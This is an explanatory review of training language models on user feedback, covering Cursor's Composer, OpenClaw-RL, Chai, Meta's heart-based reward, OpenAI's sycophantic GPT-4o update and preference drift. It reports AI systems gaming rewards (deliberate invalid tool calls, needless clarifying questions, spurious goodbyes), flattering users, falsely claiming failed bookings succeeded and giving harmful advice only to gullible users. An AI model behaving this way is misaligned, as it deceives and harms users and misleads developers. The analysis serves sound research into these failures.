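Composer twice found ways to raise its reward without helping users. Cursor's data systems originally discarded examples in which Composer called a tool in an invalid format, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for success and -1 for failure. With a 20% chance of success, the expected reward for attempting the task is $0.2 - 0.8 = -0.6$. A discarded example contributes nothing to the gradient, as if its reward were 0, so making an invalid call is the better choice. The Tab model also gets 0 for showing nothing, but Cursor's engineers want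 it to show nothing when it is likely to be wrong. They fixed the problem in Composer by counting invalid calls as failures.

The other problem was that Composer could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking a clarifying question instead, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made. Some questions are useful, but nothing in the reward made Composer stop asking once the request was clear, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. The engineers were monitoring that share, so they noticed the drop and changed the reward to stabilise it. They haven't published the change.

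Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a greater risk but also harder to get away with, because real users have work to do and won't tolerate it. They reason that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. This is true by definition, but designing such a reward is hard. Users' annoyance corrects a model only if the reward reflects it, and in both examples the reward favoured the wrong behaviour even with real users, in one case because the data systems discarded the evidence.

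### What acceptance leaves out

Programmers accept a suggestion after a glance, before running the code, so acceptance shows that the suggestion looked useful, not that it was correct, secure or easy to maintain. Whether the suggestion stays in the code is a better measure, because the programmer has had time to test and delete it. But people also keep faulty code when they don't notice the fault, and someone who can't program may have no way to notice it. Kongsilp's simulated customers had the same problem when they thanked the agent for failed attempts.

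Frequent releases make the delay harder to deal with. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the edit causes a failure three weeks later, Cursor could have released about 100 newer versions by then, and the example would be badly off-policy. A five-hour loop therefore favours outcomes that users can see within that time. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to take on longer tasks, with less frequent feedback that concerns a complete result, and are working to adapt the loop to this.

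People who give up on the product also disappear from the data. Suppose 80 programmers accept 40% of their suggestions, 20 others accept 10%, and everyone sees the same number of suggestions. The overall acceptance rate is 34%. If the 20 turn the feature off, the rate rises to 40% though the model hasn't changed, and the next updates are trained only on data from people who already liked it. A randomised comparison solves this only if the company keeps counting the people who leave, and Cursor has published no figures on how many users left. Cursor sells the product and produced all of the results itself, and nobody else has the users or logs needed to repeat the tests.

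### An agent that learns from one user's replies

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, describe a system that can retrain an agent for a single person. They built it for OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer. The researchers work at Princeton and have no direct connection to OpenClaw's core team, according to The Decoder's *OpenClaw-RL trains AI agents "simply by talking"*. Their system has four components:

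| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Policy server | Generates the agent's responses |
| Environment | Carries out the agent's actions and returns the user's reply or a tool's output; for a personal agent, this is the user's own device |
| Judge | Scores each response once the reply or output arrives |
| Trainer | Updates the weights and passes them to the policy server |

The components run asynchronously, so the agent can answer a new request while the judge scores the previous response and the trainer works on earlier ones. The trainer starts an update once it has 16 examples. It trains only on the agent's main responses, not on background work such as organising its memory. In the experiments, a model with 4 billion parameters needed eight GPUs: four for training, two for generating responses and two for the judge.

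The judge is a language model that scores each response based on what happened next. It can vote several times, with the majority deciding. A response scores 1 if the user says thanks or moves on, or if a tool runs without an error. It scores −1 if the user rephrases the request or asks for a correction, and 0 if the evidence is unclear. These rules fix in advance how some ambiguous feedback is scored. Any request for a change counts against the response, even if the response gave the user a better idea, and a tool that runs without an error counts in its favour, even if it deleted the wrong folder.

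If the user writes "you should have checked the file before editing it", the judge also extracts a hint of one to three sentences, because a score of −1 doesn't indicate what the model should change. The system then applies self-distillation with this hint, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues used the user's whole message. Wang and colleagues prefer a hint because a message may mix a correction with an unrelated question.

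The revised paper adds two measures against unstable training. The judge writes three hints, and the system picks the one that best preserves the model's four most probable tokens at each position. Picking hints this way helped in practice, although it seems to favour empty ones such as "be accurate", which would change almost nothing. A 32-billion-parameter model needed 12.5 sessions on average to learn users' preferences, compared with 16.1 when the system picked hints at random.

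The system also adjusts all four tokens, rather than only the one the model wrote, and limits how strongly a hint can affect each. Suppose the model began a response with a bold-text marker, which had a probability of 0.60, while an ordinary word had 0.20. With a hint to write plainly, the probabilities become 0.06 and 0.60. The system limits the log-ratios, −2.30 and 1.10, to −1 and 1, then multiplies them by the original probabilities. This gives the marker an advantage of −0.6 and the word 0.2, so the model learns what to write as well as what to avoid. When the researchers used only the written token, the 4-billion-parameter model needed 31.0 sessions instead of 10.3. As described, that variant also had no limit on the log-ratios, which may account for some of the difference.

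### Results with a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher

No real person used the agent in these experiments. Qwen3-32B played a student doing maths homework, a teaching assistant grading it and a teacher commenting on it. The student disliked bold text, numbered lists and other marks of AI writing, the assistant wanted detailed comments and the teacher wanted friendly ones. The opening message never mentioned these preferences. The researchers counted the sessions until the agent's first response met the preference three times in a row, and averaged five runs:

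| Method | One model per user | One model for all three |
|---|---|---|
| Scores and hints | 15.0 | 10.3 |
| Scores only | 21.1 | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.4 | 29.7 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 15.1 | 14.5 |
| Cognee, a memory system | 15.1 | 14.9 |

Scores and hints worked much better together than either did alone. The first version of the paper also found a benefit from combining them. The Decoder reports that the combination raised the student's personalisation score from 0.17 to 0.76 in eight updates, while either method alone reached 0.25. Hints alone were slower in that test but almost as good in the end, reaching 0.72 after 16 updates. They were probably slow because few replies contain a usable correction.

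Retraining compares less favourably with memory systems, which store information about the user and add it to the prompt without changing the model's weights. For a model serving one user, the obvious use of a personal agent, memory systems were as fast as retraining. Wang and colleagues point out that memories lengthen every prompt, but retraining occupied eight GPUs and leaves nothing that the user can read or correct.

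Retraining had a clear advantage only when the three users shared a model. The researchers suspect that the three preferences are related. The shared model also learned from all three users' sessions, about 31 in total by the time each user had completed ten. Each user had a different job for the agent, so the request was enough to determine whether the response should be plain, detailed or warm. The test would have been harder if the three users had wanted different styles for the same job.

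The criteria were also easy to satisfy without doing the job well. A grading comment counted as too short if it had fewer than 100 tokens, and the researchers identified friendliness by phrases such as "well done!" In one example, the untrained agent wrote "Correct answer: 189 hours." After training, it wrote five paragraphs of praise, each ending in an emoji. The student's role is also inconsistent. In the main text, the student wants to hide the use of AI, but in the printed instructions, the student wants to understand the homework and is told not to ask for help hiding AI use, so it is unclear exactly which preference the agent learned.

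OpenClaw-RL also lacks the fourth step of Cursor's loop. In the published algorithm, the trainer sends each update to the policy server without first testing whether the agent has got worse at anything else, so the user is the first person to try the updated agent. Each update uses 16 examples, so one misread reply makes up about 6% of the data for that update.

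## Chatbots trained on engagement and approval

A programmer can run a suggested function to see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot for company or for advice about a quarrel has no such test, so their reaction mostly shows how the answer felt to read. Three companies have described the results of using such reactions to shape widely used products. Chai Research picked the answers most likely to keep people talking, Meta trained a chatbot to earn heart emojis, and OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to ChatGPT's rewards and withdrew the resulting update within days.

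### Chai: keeping people talking

Chai Research runs an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* that such a chatbot should above all be engaging, and that longer conversations and return visits show whether it is. They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on novels, because ordinary dialogue data had made its answers bland. They then trained a much smaller reward model to predict how users would react to an answer. They tried several reactions as training targets, including whether the user kept writing, whether the user regenerated the answer, and how many stars the user gave it.

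Using the end of a conversation as a label requires deciding how many of the final answers to label as not engaging. Labeling the last two this way worked best. In a conversation with ten answers, the first eight then count as engaging and the last two do not, even if the user left for a reason unrelated to the answers.

At every turn the chatbot wrote four answers, and the user saw the one with the highest predicted engagement. This method, best-of-n selection, does not change the language model's weights, which limits how much it can distort the chatbot's behavior. If a habit occurs in 1% of answers, the chance that at least one of four samples shows it is $1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$, so selection can make the habit at most about four times as common.

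In the most informative test, separate groups of new users talked for thirty days to a chatbot that used one of three reward models or none. The table shows changes relative to the chatbot without a reward model.

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Regenerated answers | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go on writing | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| Not regenerate the answer | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
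| Do both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

The label that produced the longest conversations also produced the lowest retention. The retention figures have margins of about 4.5 points each. If these are standard errors, the gap between the first two rows is about two standard errors, so their order is probably right. According to the paper's abstract, conversations became up to 70% longer, which "translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. In the thirty-day test, however, the chatbot with that rise in retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and a developer who looked only at length would have chosen a different one.

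Star ratings were less useful. The app asked for them on 5% of answers, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars. Selecting for four stars lengthened conversations by 1.2%, which is within the margin of error, while selecting for at least three lengthened them by 9.8%. Avoiding answers that people disliked evidently helped more than seeking the ones they rated highest. Delivery also mattered, as at compar:IA, and one second of artificial delay shortened conversations by 3%.

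Irvine and colleagues measured how much people used the app but not whether using it did them any good. That may be reasonable for entertainment, but Chai's chatbots also act as friends and mentors. The paper is visibly a draft, with "X%" in place of some results.

### Meta: predicting a heart

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold a message and choose a heart, called a Love reaction. Only about one message in a thousand gets one. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the reaction as an implicit signal, but users choose to give it.

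They preferred hearts to thumbs-up partly because hearts correlated more strongly with retention. When the share of a new user's answers that received a heart on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. People who already like a product may both give hearts and come back, so this doesn't show that earning more hearts makes anyone return. Even if the whole correlation were causal, the effect would be tiny. Raising a base rate of 0.1% by 28% adds 0.028 percentage points, which would increase the odds of staying by about 0.02%.

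The reward model, based on Llama 3 8B, reads up to ten turns of conversation and estimates the probability that the latest answer will get a heart. The researchers trained it on a million examples, raising the share of hearts to 10% so that the model would see enough of them. Each example contains a single answer rather than a pair to compare. To test whether this matters, the researchers split up the pairs in a dataset of annotators' preferences and trained a model on single answers labelled good or bad. This model ranked answers only about 3% less accurately than one trained on pairs.

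The Love model's average score closely tracked the change in hearts that Meta observed when it tried ten earlier versions of the chatbot on users, with a correlation of 0.95. But the model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals, because people rarely give hearts to a chatbot that has turned them down. Filtering the training data barely helped with the refusals, so the researchers relied on a separate safety reward to preserve them.

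They then trained Llama 3 70B with three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and Love, each with its own set of prompts. The model wrote four answers to each prompt and learned from the best one, with a KL penalty. This turns Chai's selection method into a training method. Each round started from a model that earlier selections had already changed, so the total change could exceed Chai's fourfold limit, which applies to a single selection.

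Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3 in every version. The moderate variant added Love with a weight of 0.1, and the aggressive variant added it with a weight of 0.3. Each version answered at least a million prompts in a live comparison.

| Measure | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per million answers | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
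| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Refusals of acceptable requests | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Love reactions rose by 9.7% for the moderate variant (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 18.7%) and by 28% for the aggressive one (18.7% to 37.4%). These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one user can give many Love reactions, so the true uncertainty is larger and the moderate variant's gain could be due to chance. The largest increases came in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship.

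Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate variant and 16% for the aggressive one, but these percentages mean little because a reward model's scores have no natural zero. The difference between two scores is meaningful because it corresponds to how often annotators would prefer one answer to the other. The aggressive variant's average loss of 0.25 corresponds to annotators preferring the baseline's answer 56% of the time, since $\sigma(0.25) \approx 0.56$. For the moderate variant, the figure would be 52%. The paper's introduction claims that training maintained helpfulness and safety. This is roughly fair for the moderate variant's helpfulness, but safety violations rose by more than a percentage point in both variants.

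The researchers also found reward hacking. People often give a heart as they leave, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The aggressive variant learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye at every turn. The paper reports visible reward hacking only for the aggressive variant, although the frequency of "bye" nearly tripled in the moderate one. Both variants asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

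The goodbyes explain little of the gain, however. If such messages are twice as likely to earn a heart and their share rises by 2.1 percentage points, hearts increase by about 2%, compared with the total increase of 28%. Most of the rest probably came from a change of tone. The answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Users did give more hearts, so the policy was not simply exploiting errors in its reward model.

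A warmer tone can come with more wrong answers, which heart reactions don't reveal. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) estimates that such training raised the rate of wrong answers by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary prompts and by 11.0 points when the prompt included a user's mistaken belief. None of Meta's metrics for the three variants measures factual accuracy.

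The two companies' signals also rewarded opposite behaviour. A farewell is about the worst answer a chatbot can give under Chai's continuation label, but one of the best under Meta's label. Both labels are supposed to measure satisfaction, but optimising either one encouraged behaviour that scored well for other reasons.

### OpenAI: an update that testers liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Users complained almost at once that it flattered them. The tendency to agree with or praise people when the facts don't justify it is usually called sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) adds that the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring an earlier version of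 the model the next day.

OpenAI admitted in its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second post, OpenAI explained that the update combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One was an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so it "likely" amplified the shift.

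A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can add up. Suppose the rewards together favour a candid answer over a flattering one by 0.35, and each of three changes moves the balance 0.15 towards flattery. With one change the candid answer still leads by 0.20, and with two it leads by 0.05. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.10, a reversal that testing the changes one at a time would not have revealed.

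OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Later research makes a broad effect more plausible. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models questions designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Placing a one-paragraph user profile directly before the question raised the rate of unwarranted agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were synthetic, so the figures measure how sensitive the models are to a profile, not how often this happens in practice.

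The newspaper investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) gives a simpler explanation of the April update. It reports that OpenAI's teams identified one cause, too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. OpenAI has not published an experiment that removes the changes one by one, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed. That data is unlikely to explain everything, because the late-March version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too, according to a remark by its chief executive, Sam Altman, about "the last couple of" updates. That version predates the additional reward signal, although OpenAI was already using thumbs data in some form.

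Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that these users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of users' positive reactions and later called this the wrong decision.

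Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to the process and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even when live comparisons look good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try models before release in some cases, and revise its use of feedback to emphasise long-term satisfaction.

The commercial pressure continued. GPT-5, released in August 2025, was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases don't show what part any reward signal played,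 but thumbs-up rates and daily visits would not have revealed them.

### Learning to target a gullible minority

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had shown a more extreme version of this problem in a simulation some months earlier. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. They used KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad, so it needs no pairs. After each round of training, the new model talked to more simulated users, and the next round used their feedback.

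The model started out safe in almost all the situations designed for the experiment, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It learned to encourage users who wanted support for taking drugs or stealing. It also learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed, because the user couldn't see the error and reacted badly to hearing about it.

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for conversations about personal problems. The researchers therefore made only some of the users in those conversations gullible and had the rest reward good advice. Even when only 2% of the users were gullible, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and to give harmful advice only to them.

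A calculation with invented numbers shows why so few gullible users are enough. Suppose good advice pleases 80% of ordinary users and 40% of gullible ones, while harmful encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of gullible ones.

| Strategy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Good advice for everybody | $0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.4 = 0.792$ |
| Harmful encouragement for everybody | $0.98 \times 0.1 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.116$ |
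| Harmful encouragement for gullible users only | $0.98 \times 0.8 + 0.02 \times 0.9 = 0.802$ |

Targeting gets the most approval, but it raises the average by only one percentage point, so a developer who tracks the average would see a slight improvement and no sign of harm. The chatbot adapts to each user, as personalisation is meant to, but it does so to win approval rather than to help the user.

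The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data, even when it made up 75% of the training examples, did little to reduce the harmful advice, but it raised the model's scores on safety benchmarks, which made the problem harder to detect. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data often reduced the behaviour, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and began to talk users out of booking. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after training, and they did not change at all when 2% of users were gullible.

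All the users were simulated, and the researchers designed them to reward harm. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and exploit such users if they exist, but it doesn't measure how many there are. In most runs the gullible users' descriptions contained hints of their gullibility, though the effect persisted when the researchers removed the hints. The same behaviour emerged in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. All of these models are from 2024. The newer evidence comes mainly from conversation logs, preference data and experiments with people, and none of it repeats this training on a current model.

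### Why approval and benefit come apart

Part of the explanation is that users rate an answer before its consequences arrive, and often without seeing what the chatbot did. But approval can diverge from benefit even for a well-informed user, because being agreed with is pleasant in itself. Let $b$ be the lasting benefit of an answer and $g$ the gratification it gives apart from that benefit, and suppose that approval is their sum, $s = b + g$. If the relationships are linear, then selecting answers for approval changes the expected benefit, per unit of approval gained, by

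$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(b,s)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(b) + \mathrm{Cov}(b,g)}{\mathrm{Var}(s)}.$$

For coding help, answers might vary more in benefit (a standard deviation of 2) than in gratification (1), with no correlation between them. Each unit of approval then brings $4/5 = 0.8$ units of benefit. For advice about a quarrel, benefit might have a standard deviation of 1 and gratification 2, with a correlation of −0.6 because the useful answer is often unwelcome. Each unit of approval then brings $(1 - 1.2)/2.6 \approx -0.08$ units of benefit, so training on approval makes the advice slightly worse, even though users value benefit as much as they do in coding. Meta's largest gains came in roleplay, relationships and companionship, which seem more likely to resemble the quarrel than the coding help.

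Experiments with people suggest that the negative correlation is real. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed conflicts with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again, but they were less willing to repair the conflict. This may be partly because the sycophantic answers mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. Training an assistant on ratings or return visits would push it towards these answers.

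Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence in logs from a real chatbot. In *Who's in Charge?*, they searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that it might be distorting users' beliefs, making value judgements for them or taking over personal decisions. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. This is a correlation, and people may just rate emotional conversations more generously.

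The same study shows that developers can't rely on users' regret to correct the ratings. In about 50 cases, people sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, and many regretted it immediately. In about 50 others, people adopted conspiracy theories or similar beliefs that Claude had validated, and some acted on them. Most of these people kept their new beliefs, so they might well have given another thumbs-up if a developer had asked them later.

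The evidence on long-term use is more mixed. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that heavier use of companion chatbots predicted lower well-being later, through continued heavy use. The associations were small (−0.02 to −0.03) and statistically weak (p-values between 0.025 and 0.048). *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to daily sessions with a chatbot or word games. Of those who answered a survey four weeks after the study, 22% had kept using the chatbot and 62% had kept playing the games. Companion chatbots are therefore not necessarily habit-forming, though we can infer little from this about one trained to keep people coming back.

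### Annotators, mixed rewards and independent checks

Defenders of user feedback can reply that annotators reward flattery too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this by having an AI grader score how much answers in three preference datasets agreed with the user. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer agreed more than the rejected one minus how often it agreed less.

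| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public comparison site | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Overall, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the site's visitors did. Much of this agreement was harmless because the user was often right. When the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter, the visitors favoured agreement far more strongly, while the annotators for Community Alignment slightly favoured correction. The size of this gap is uncertain because the datasets contain different questions and answers, and some of the figures in the last column may be based on little more than 100 comparisons. The gap still fits the idea that people judge flattery more leniently when it is aimed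 at them. Developers can also choose annotators and rewrite their instructions, which they can't do with users.

Williams and colleagues also point out that users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model can adapt its flattery to each user. But a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

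Replacing people with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on instructions that emphasised these values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when they emphasised the opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect, and with randomly chosen values the differences went in both directions.

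Sycophancy does not begin with any one kind of reward, either. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) examined 13 open models at different stages of training. They found that giving up a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every model after it. Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, so the habit may arise without preference data, though such data can strengthen it.

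Mixing rewards can limit the damage, as Meta's moderate variant suggests, but how much depends on the weights. OpenAI had a primary reward that restrained sycophancy until other changes weakened it. In a weighted sum, a high enough Love score can make up for an unhelpful answer. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. This should stop a chatbot from saying goodbye to someone who has just greeted it, but it would not stop flattery that also scores well on helpfulness. Sharma and colleagues found that even a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness sometimes scored the more disempowering answer higher.

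Developers can also judge a model by measures they didn't use to train it. At Chai, thirty-day retention showed that conversation length was a weak measure. But a return rate can't reveal flattery if flattery brings people back, and OpenAI's update passed that test. A better check would be to keep a random group of users on the older model and compare how both groups fare over months, including what they think of the advice after acting on it. Developers would have to examine vulnerable users separately, since harm to 2% of people hardly changes an average. Williams and colleagues also recommend inspecting suspicious answers to the kinds of prompts used in training, because general benchmarks may never trigger the learned behaviour.

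*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that reducing users' influence on a model can make it less reliable if the model also stops responding to good reasons. When a user points out a real mistake, the model should change its answer, and every method that learns from follow-up messages assumes that some users' corrections are right.

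## Preferences that differ between people and change over time

Even honest, well-informed reactions can conflict, because people want different things and change their minds. RLHF and DPO both assume a single reward $r(x,y)$ that depends only on the prompt $x$ and the answer $y$. A developer has to make the reward also depend on the user to follow preferences that differ between people, and on time to follow preferences that change.

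### One reward for a divided audience

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users always prefer brief answers, 40% always prefer long ones, and all users react equally often. A reward model fitted to the pooled reactions predicts that a brief answer wins 60% of the time, so it scores brief answers higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. This gap comes from disagreement between users, but training the policy on it has the same effect as if every user mildly preferred brief answers. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that writes both kinds equally often, the best policy multiplies the odds of a brief answer by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$ and writes brief answers 98% of the time.

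About 60% of the answers then suit the person who asked. If the policy instead matched the audience's mix of preferences by writing brief answers at random 60% of the time, only $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ would. To do better than 60%, the policy needs some information about the person asking.

Pooling also gives more weight to users who react more often. If the 40% of users who like long answers react twice as often as the others, they supply $0.8/1.4 \approx 57\%$ of the data, and training makes the answers long even though most users want short ones.

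### Groups, profiles and separate weights

A developer can give the model the user's group as an input, as Wiliński and colleagues did with adults and children. Suppose 60% of users are programmers, of whom 80% prefer brief answers, and the other 40% are students, of whom 30% prefer brief answers. Giving each group the length that most of its members prefer satisfies $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.7 = 76\%$ of users. But students who prefer brief answers are worse off than under the pooled reward.

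A user's own behaviour is better evidence of their preferences than the group they belong to, once there is enough of it. If each reaction independently matches the user's true preference 80% of the time, the majority of five reactions is right 94% of the time. The group is still useful as a starting guess. If 80% of programmers prefer short answers and a programmer's first reaction favours a long one, the two pieces of evidence cancel exactly, and the system should wait for another reaction before deciding.

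The system also has to store what it learns. A written profile or memory goes into the prompt, so it takes effect at once and the user can correct it, but it helps only if the model can act on it. Separate weights for each user can capture habits that are hard to describe, but the developer has to train and store them for every user, and most users produce little data. In the OpenClaw-RL experiments, retraining a model for one user was no faster than giving it a memory.

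Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-efficient Personalization of Large Language Model Alignment with Multidimensional User Preference Data*, try to learn more from each comparison a user makes. Automated checks score every answer on qualities such as accuracy and clarity. If a user prefers an answer that is 0.3 points more accurate and 0.1 points less clear, the method infers that the user would also accept a loss of 0.2 points of clarity for a gain of 0.6 points of accuracy. It then shows the user only pairs that earlier choices don't settle. The inference can fail for large differences, since someone who tolerates a slightly unclear answer may reject an incomprehensible one. The method also discards a comparison that clearly contradicts everything it has inferred so far. This protects it from mistakes but could also discard the first signs that the user's preference has changed.

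Individual choices are hard to predict even with a record of each person's behaviour. *Rushes* is a dataset of 44,226 choices that 8,167 people made in six interactive stories. The choices were clearly not random, but language models, including GPT-5, predicted them no better than simple baselines. The dataset has only about five choices per person, so the models had little information about each person.

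### Learning group opinions from advertisements

In *ALPHA*, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tried to teach models the views of different groups from recorded actions instead of annotations. They collected 1,474,367 advertisements by 122,636 advertisers from Meta's public Ad Library, which breaks down each ad's audience by US region, age and gender. Because larger groups account for more views, the researchers adjusted for population. For example, California has about 12% of the US population, so if it accounts for 16% of an ad's views, its share of views is about 1.3 times its share of the population. The researchers took a higher share than expected as a sign of interest.

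To check whether such data reflect opinions, they compared groups in pairs. People in regions with similar ad audiences also gave similar answers in Pew Research Center surveys, with a correlation of 0.87 between the two kinds of similarity. For groups defined by age and gender, the correlation was 0.65. Pew often divides the United States into only four regions, and if the researchers did the same, the 0.87 correlation is based on six pairs.

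The researchers then made about 50 million training examples from the ads. The models had to write an ad for a given group, predict which group an ad would appeal to most, adapt an ad from one group to another, or make an ad more effective. After fine-tuning four Llama chat models on these examples, they tested the models on survey questions. The table shows how closely the models' answers matched the real ones before and after fine-tuning, with 100 as a perfect match.

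| Model | US public | A specified group | Public in a specified year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 83.6 → 85.2 | 79.1 → 82.0 | 74.2 → 75.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 83.9 → 85.2 | Not reported | 77.8 → 78.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 81.2 → 85.8 | 81.1 → 83.5 | 73.7 → 76.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 85.1 → 86.7 | 82.4 → 83.2 | 77.2 → 81.3 |

All the scores rose, mostly by one to four points. The audiences' behaviour may not have caused the gains, because the comparison models had not seen the ads at all. A model trained on the same ads with shuffled audiences would have been a better control. Results on cultural knowledge are also hard to trust. For example, the 7B model's two scores on CultureBank, a collection of cultural norms, match those of the untrained Llama 3 8B to two decimal places, which may be a copying error.

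The data also don't show what people did with the ads. The paper describes likes, shares and comments as the kind of behaviour to learn from, but the Ad Library records who saw an ad, which depends partly on whom the advertiser targeted. Adjusting for population doesn't remove the effect of targeting. If advertisers show cosmetics mainly to young women, a model may learn the advertisers' assumptions about young women along with the women's actual interests.

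Even accurate group opinions would not show how a chatbot should answer an individual. A Texan man who asks about renewable energy probably doesn't want the average Texan man's opinion repeated to him. More worryingly, making ads more effective was among the training tasks that most improved the match with public opinion, so training that teaches a model about a group also teaches it to persuade that group.

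Bhattacharyya and colleagues also tested the models on surveys from March to August 2023, after the original models' training data ended. The 13B model's score rose from 83.0 to 84.7 and the 70B model's from 84.9 to 85.2. They present this as generalisation to later opinions. However, they set aside ads published after June 2023 for testing, so the training ads apparently run well past September 2022, when Llama 2's own data ends. The gain may come from the newer data alone, which would still help keep a model up to date.

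### Discounting old evidence

Preference drift is a change in what a user or a population prefers over time. Suppose a user's log contains 250 reactions, 90% of which favour brief answers, followed by 100 reactions, only 10% of which do. If all reactions are weighted equally, the estimated preference for brevity is $(225+10)/350 \approx 67\%$. A model that followed this estimate would keep writing brief answers, even though the user now prefers long ones 90% of the time.

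A developer can instead multiply a reaction's weight by a discount $\gamma$ for every step of its age. With $\gamma = 0.98$, the latest reaction has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.98, and so on. The recent 100 reactions then have a total weight of 43.4 and the older 250 a total of 6.6, so the estimate becomes

$$\frac{0.1 \times 43.4 + 0.9 \times 6.6}{43.4 + 6.6} \approx 21\%.$$

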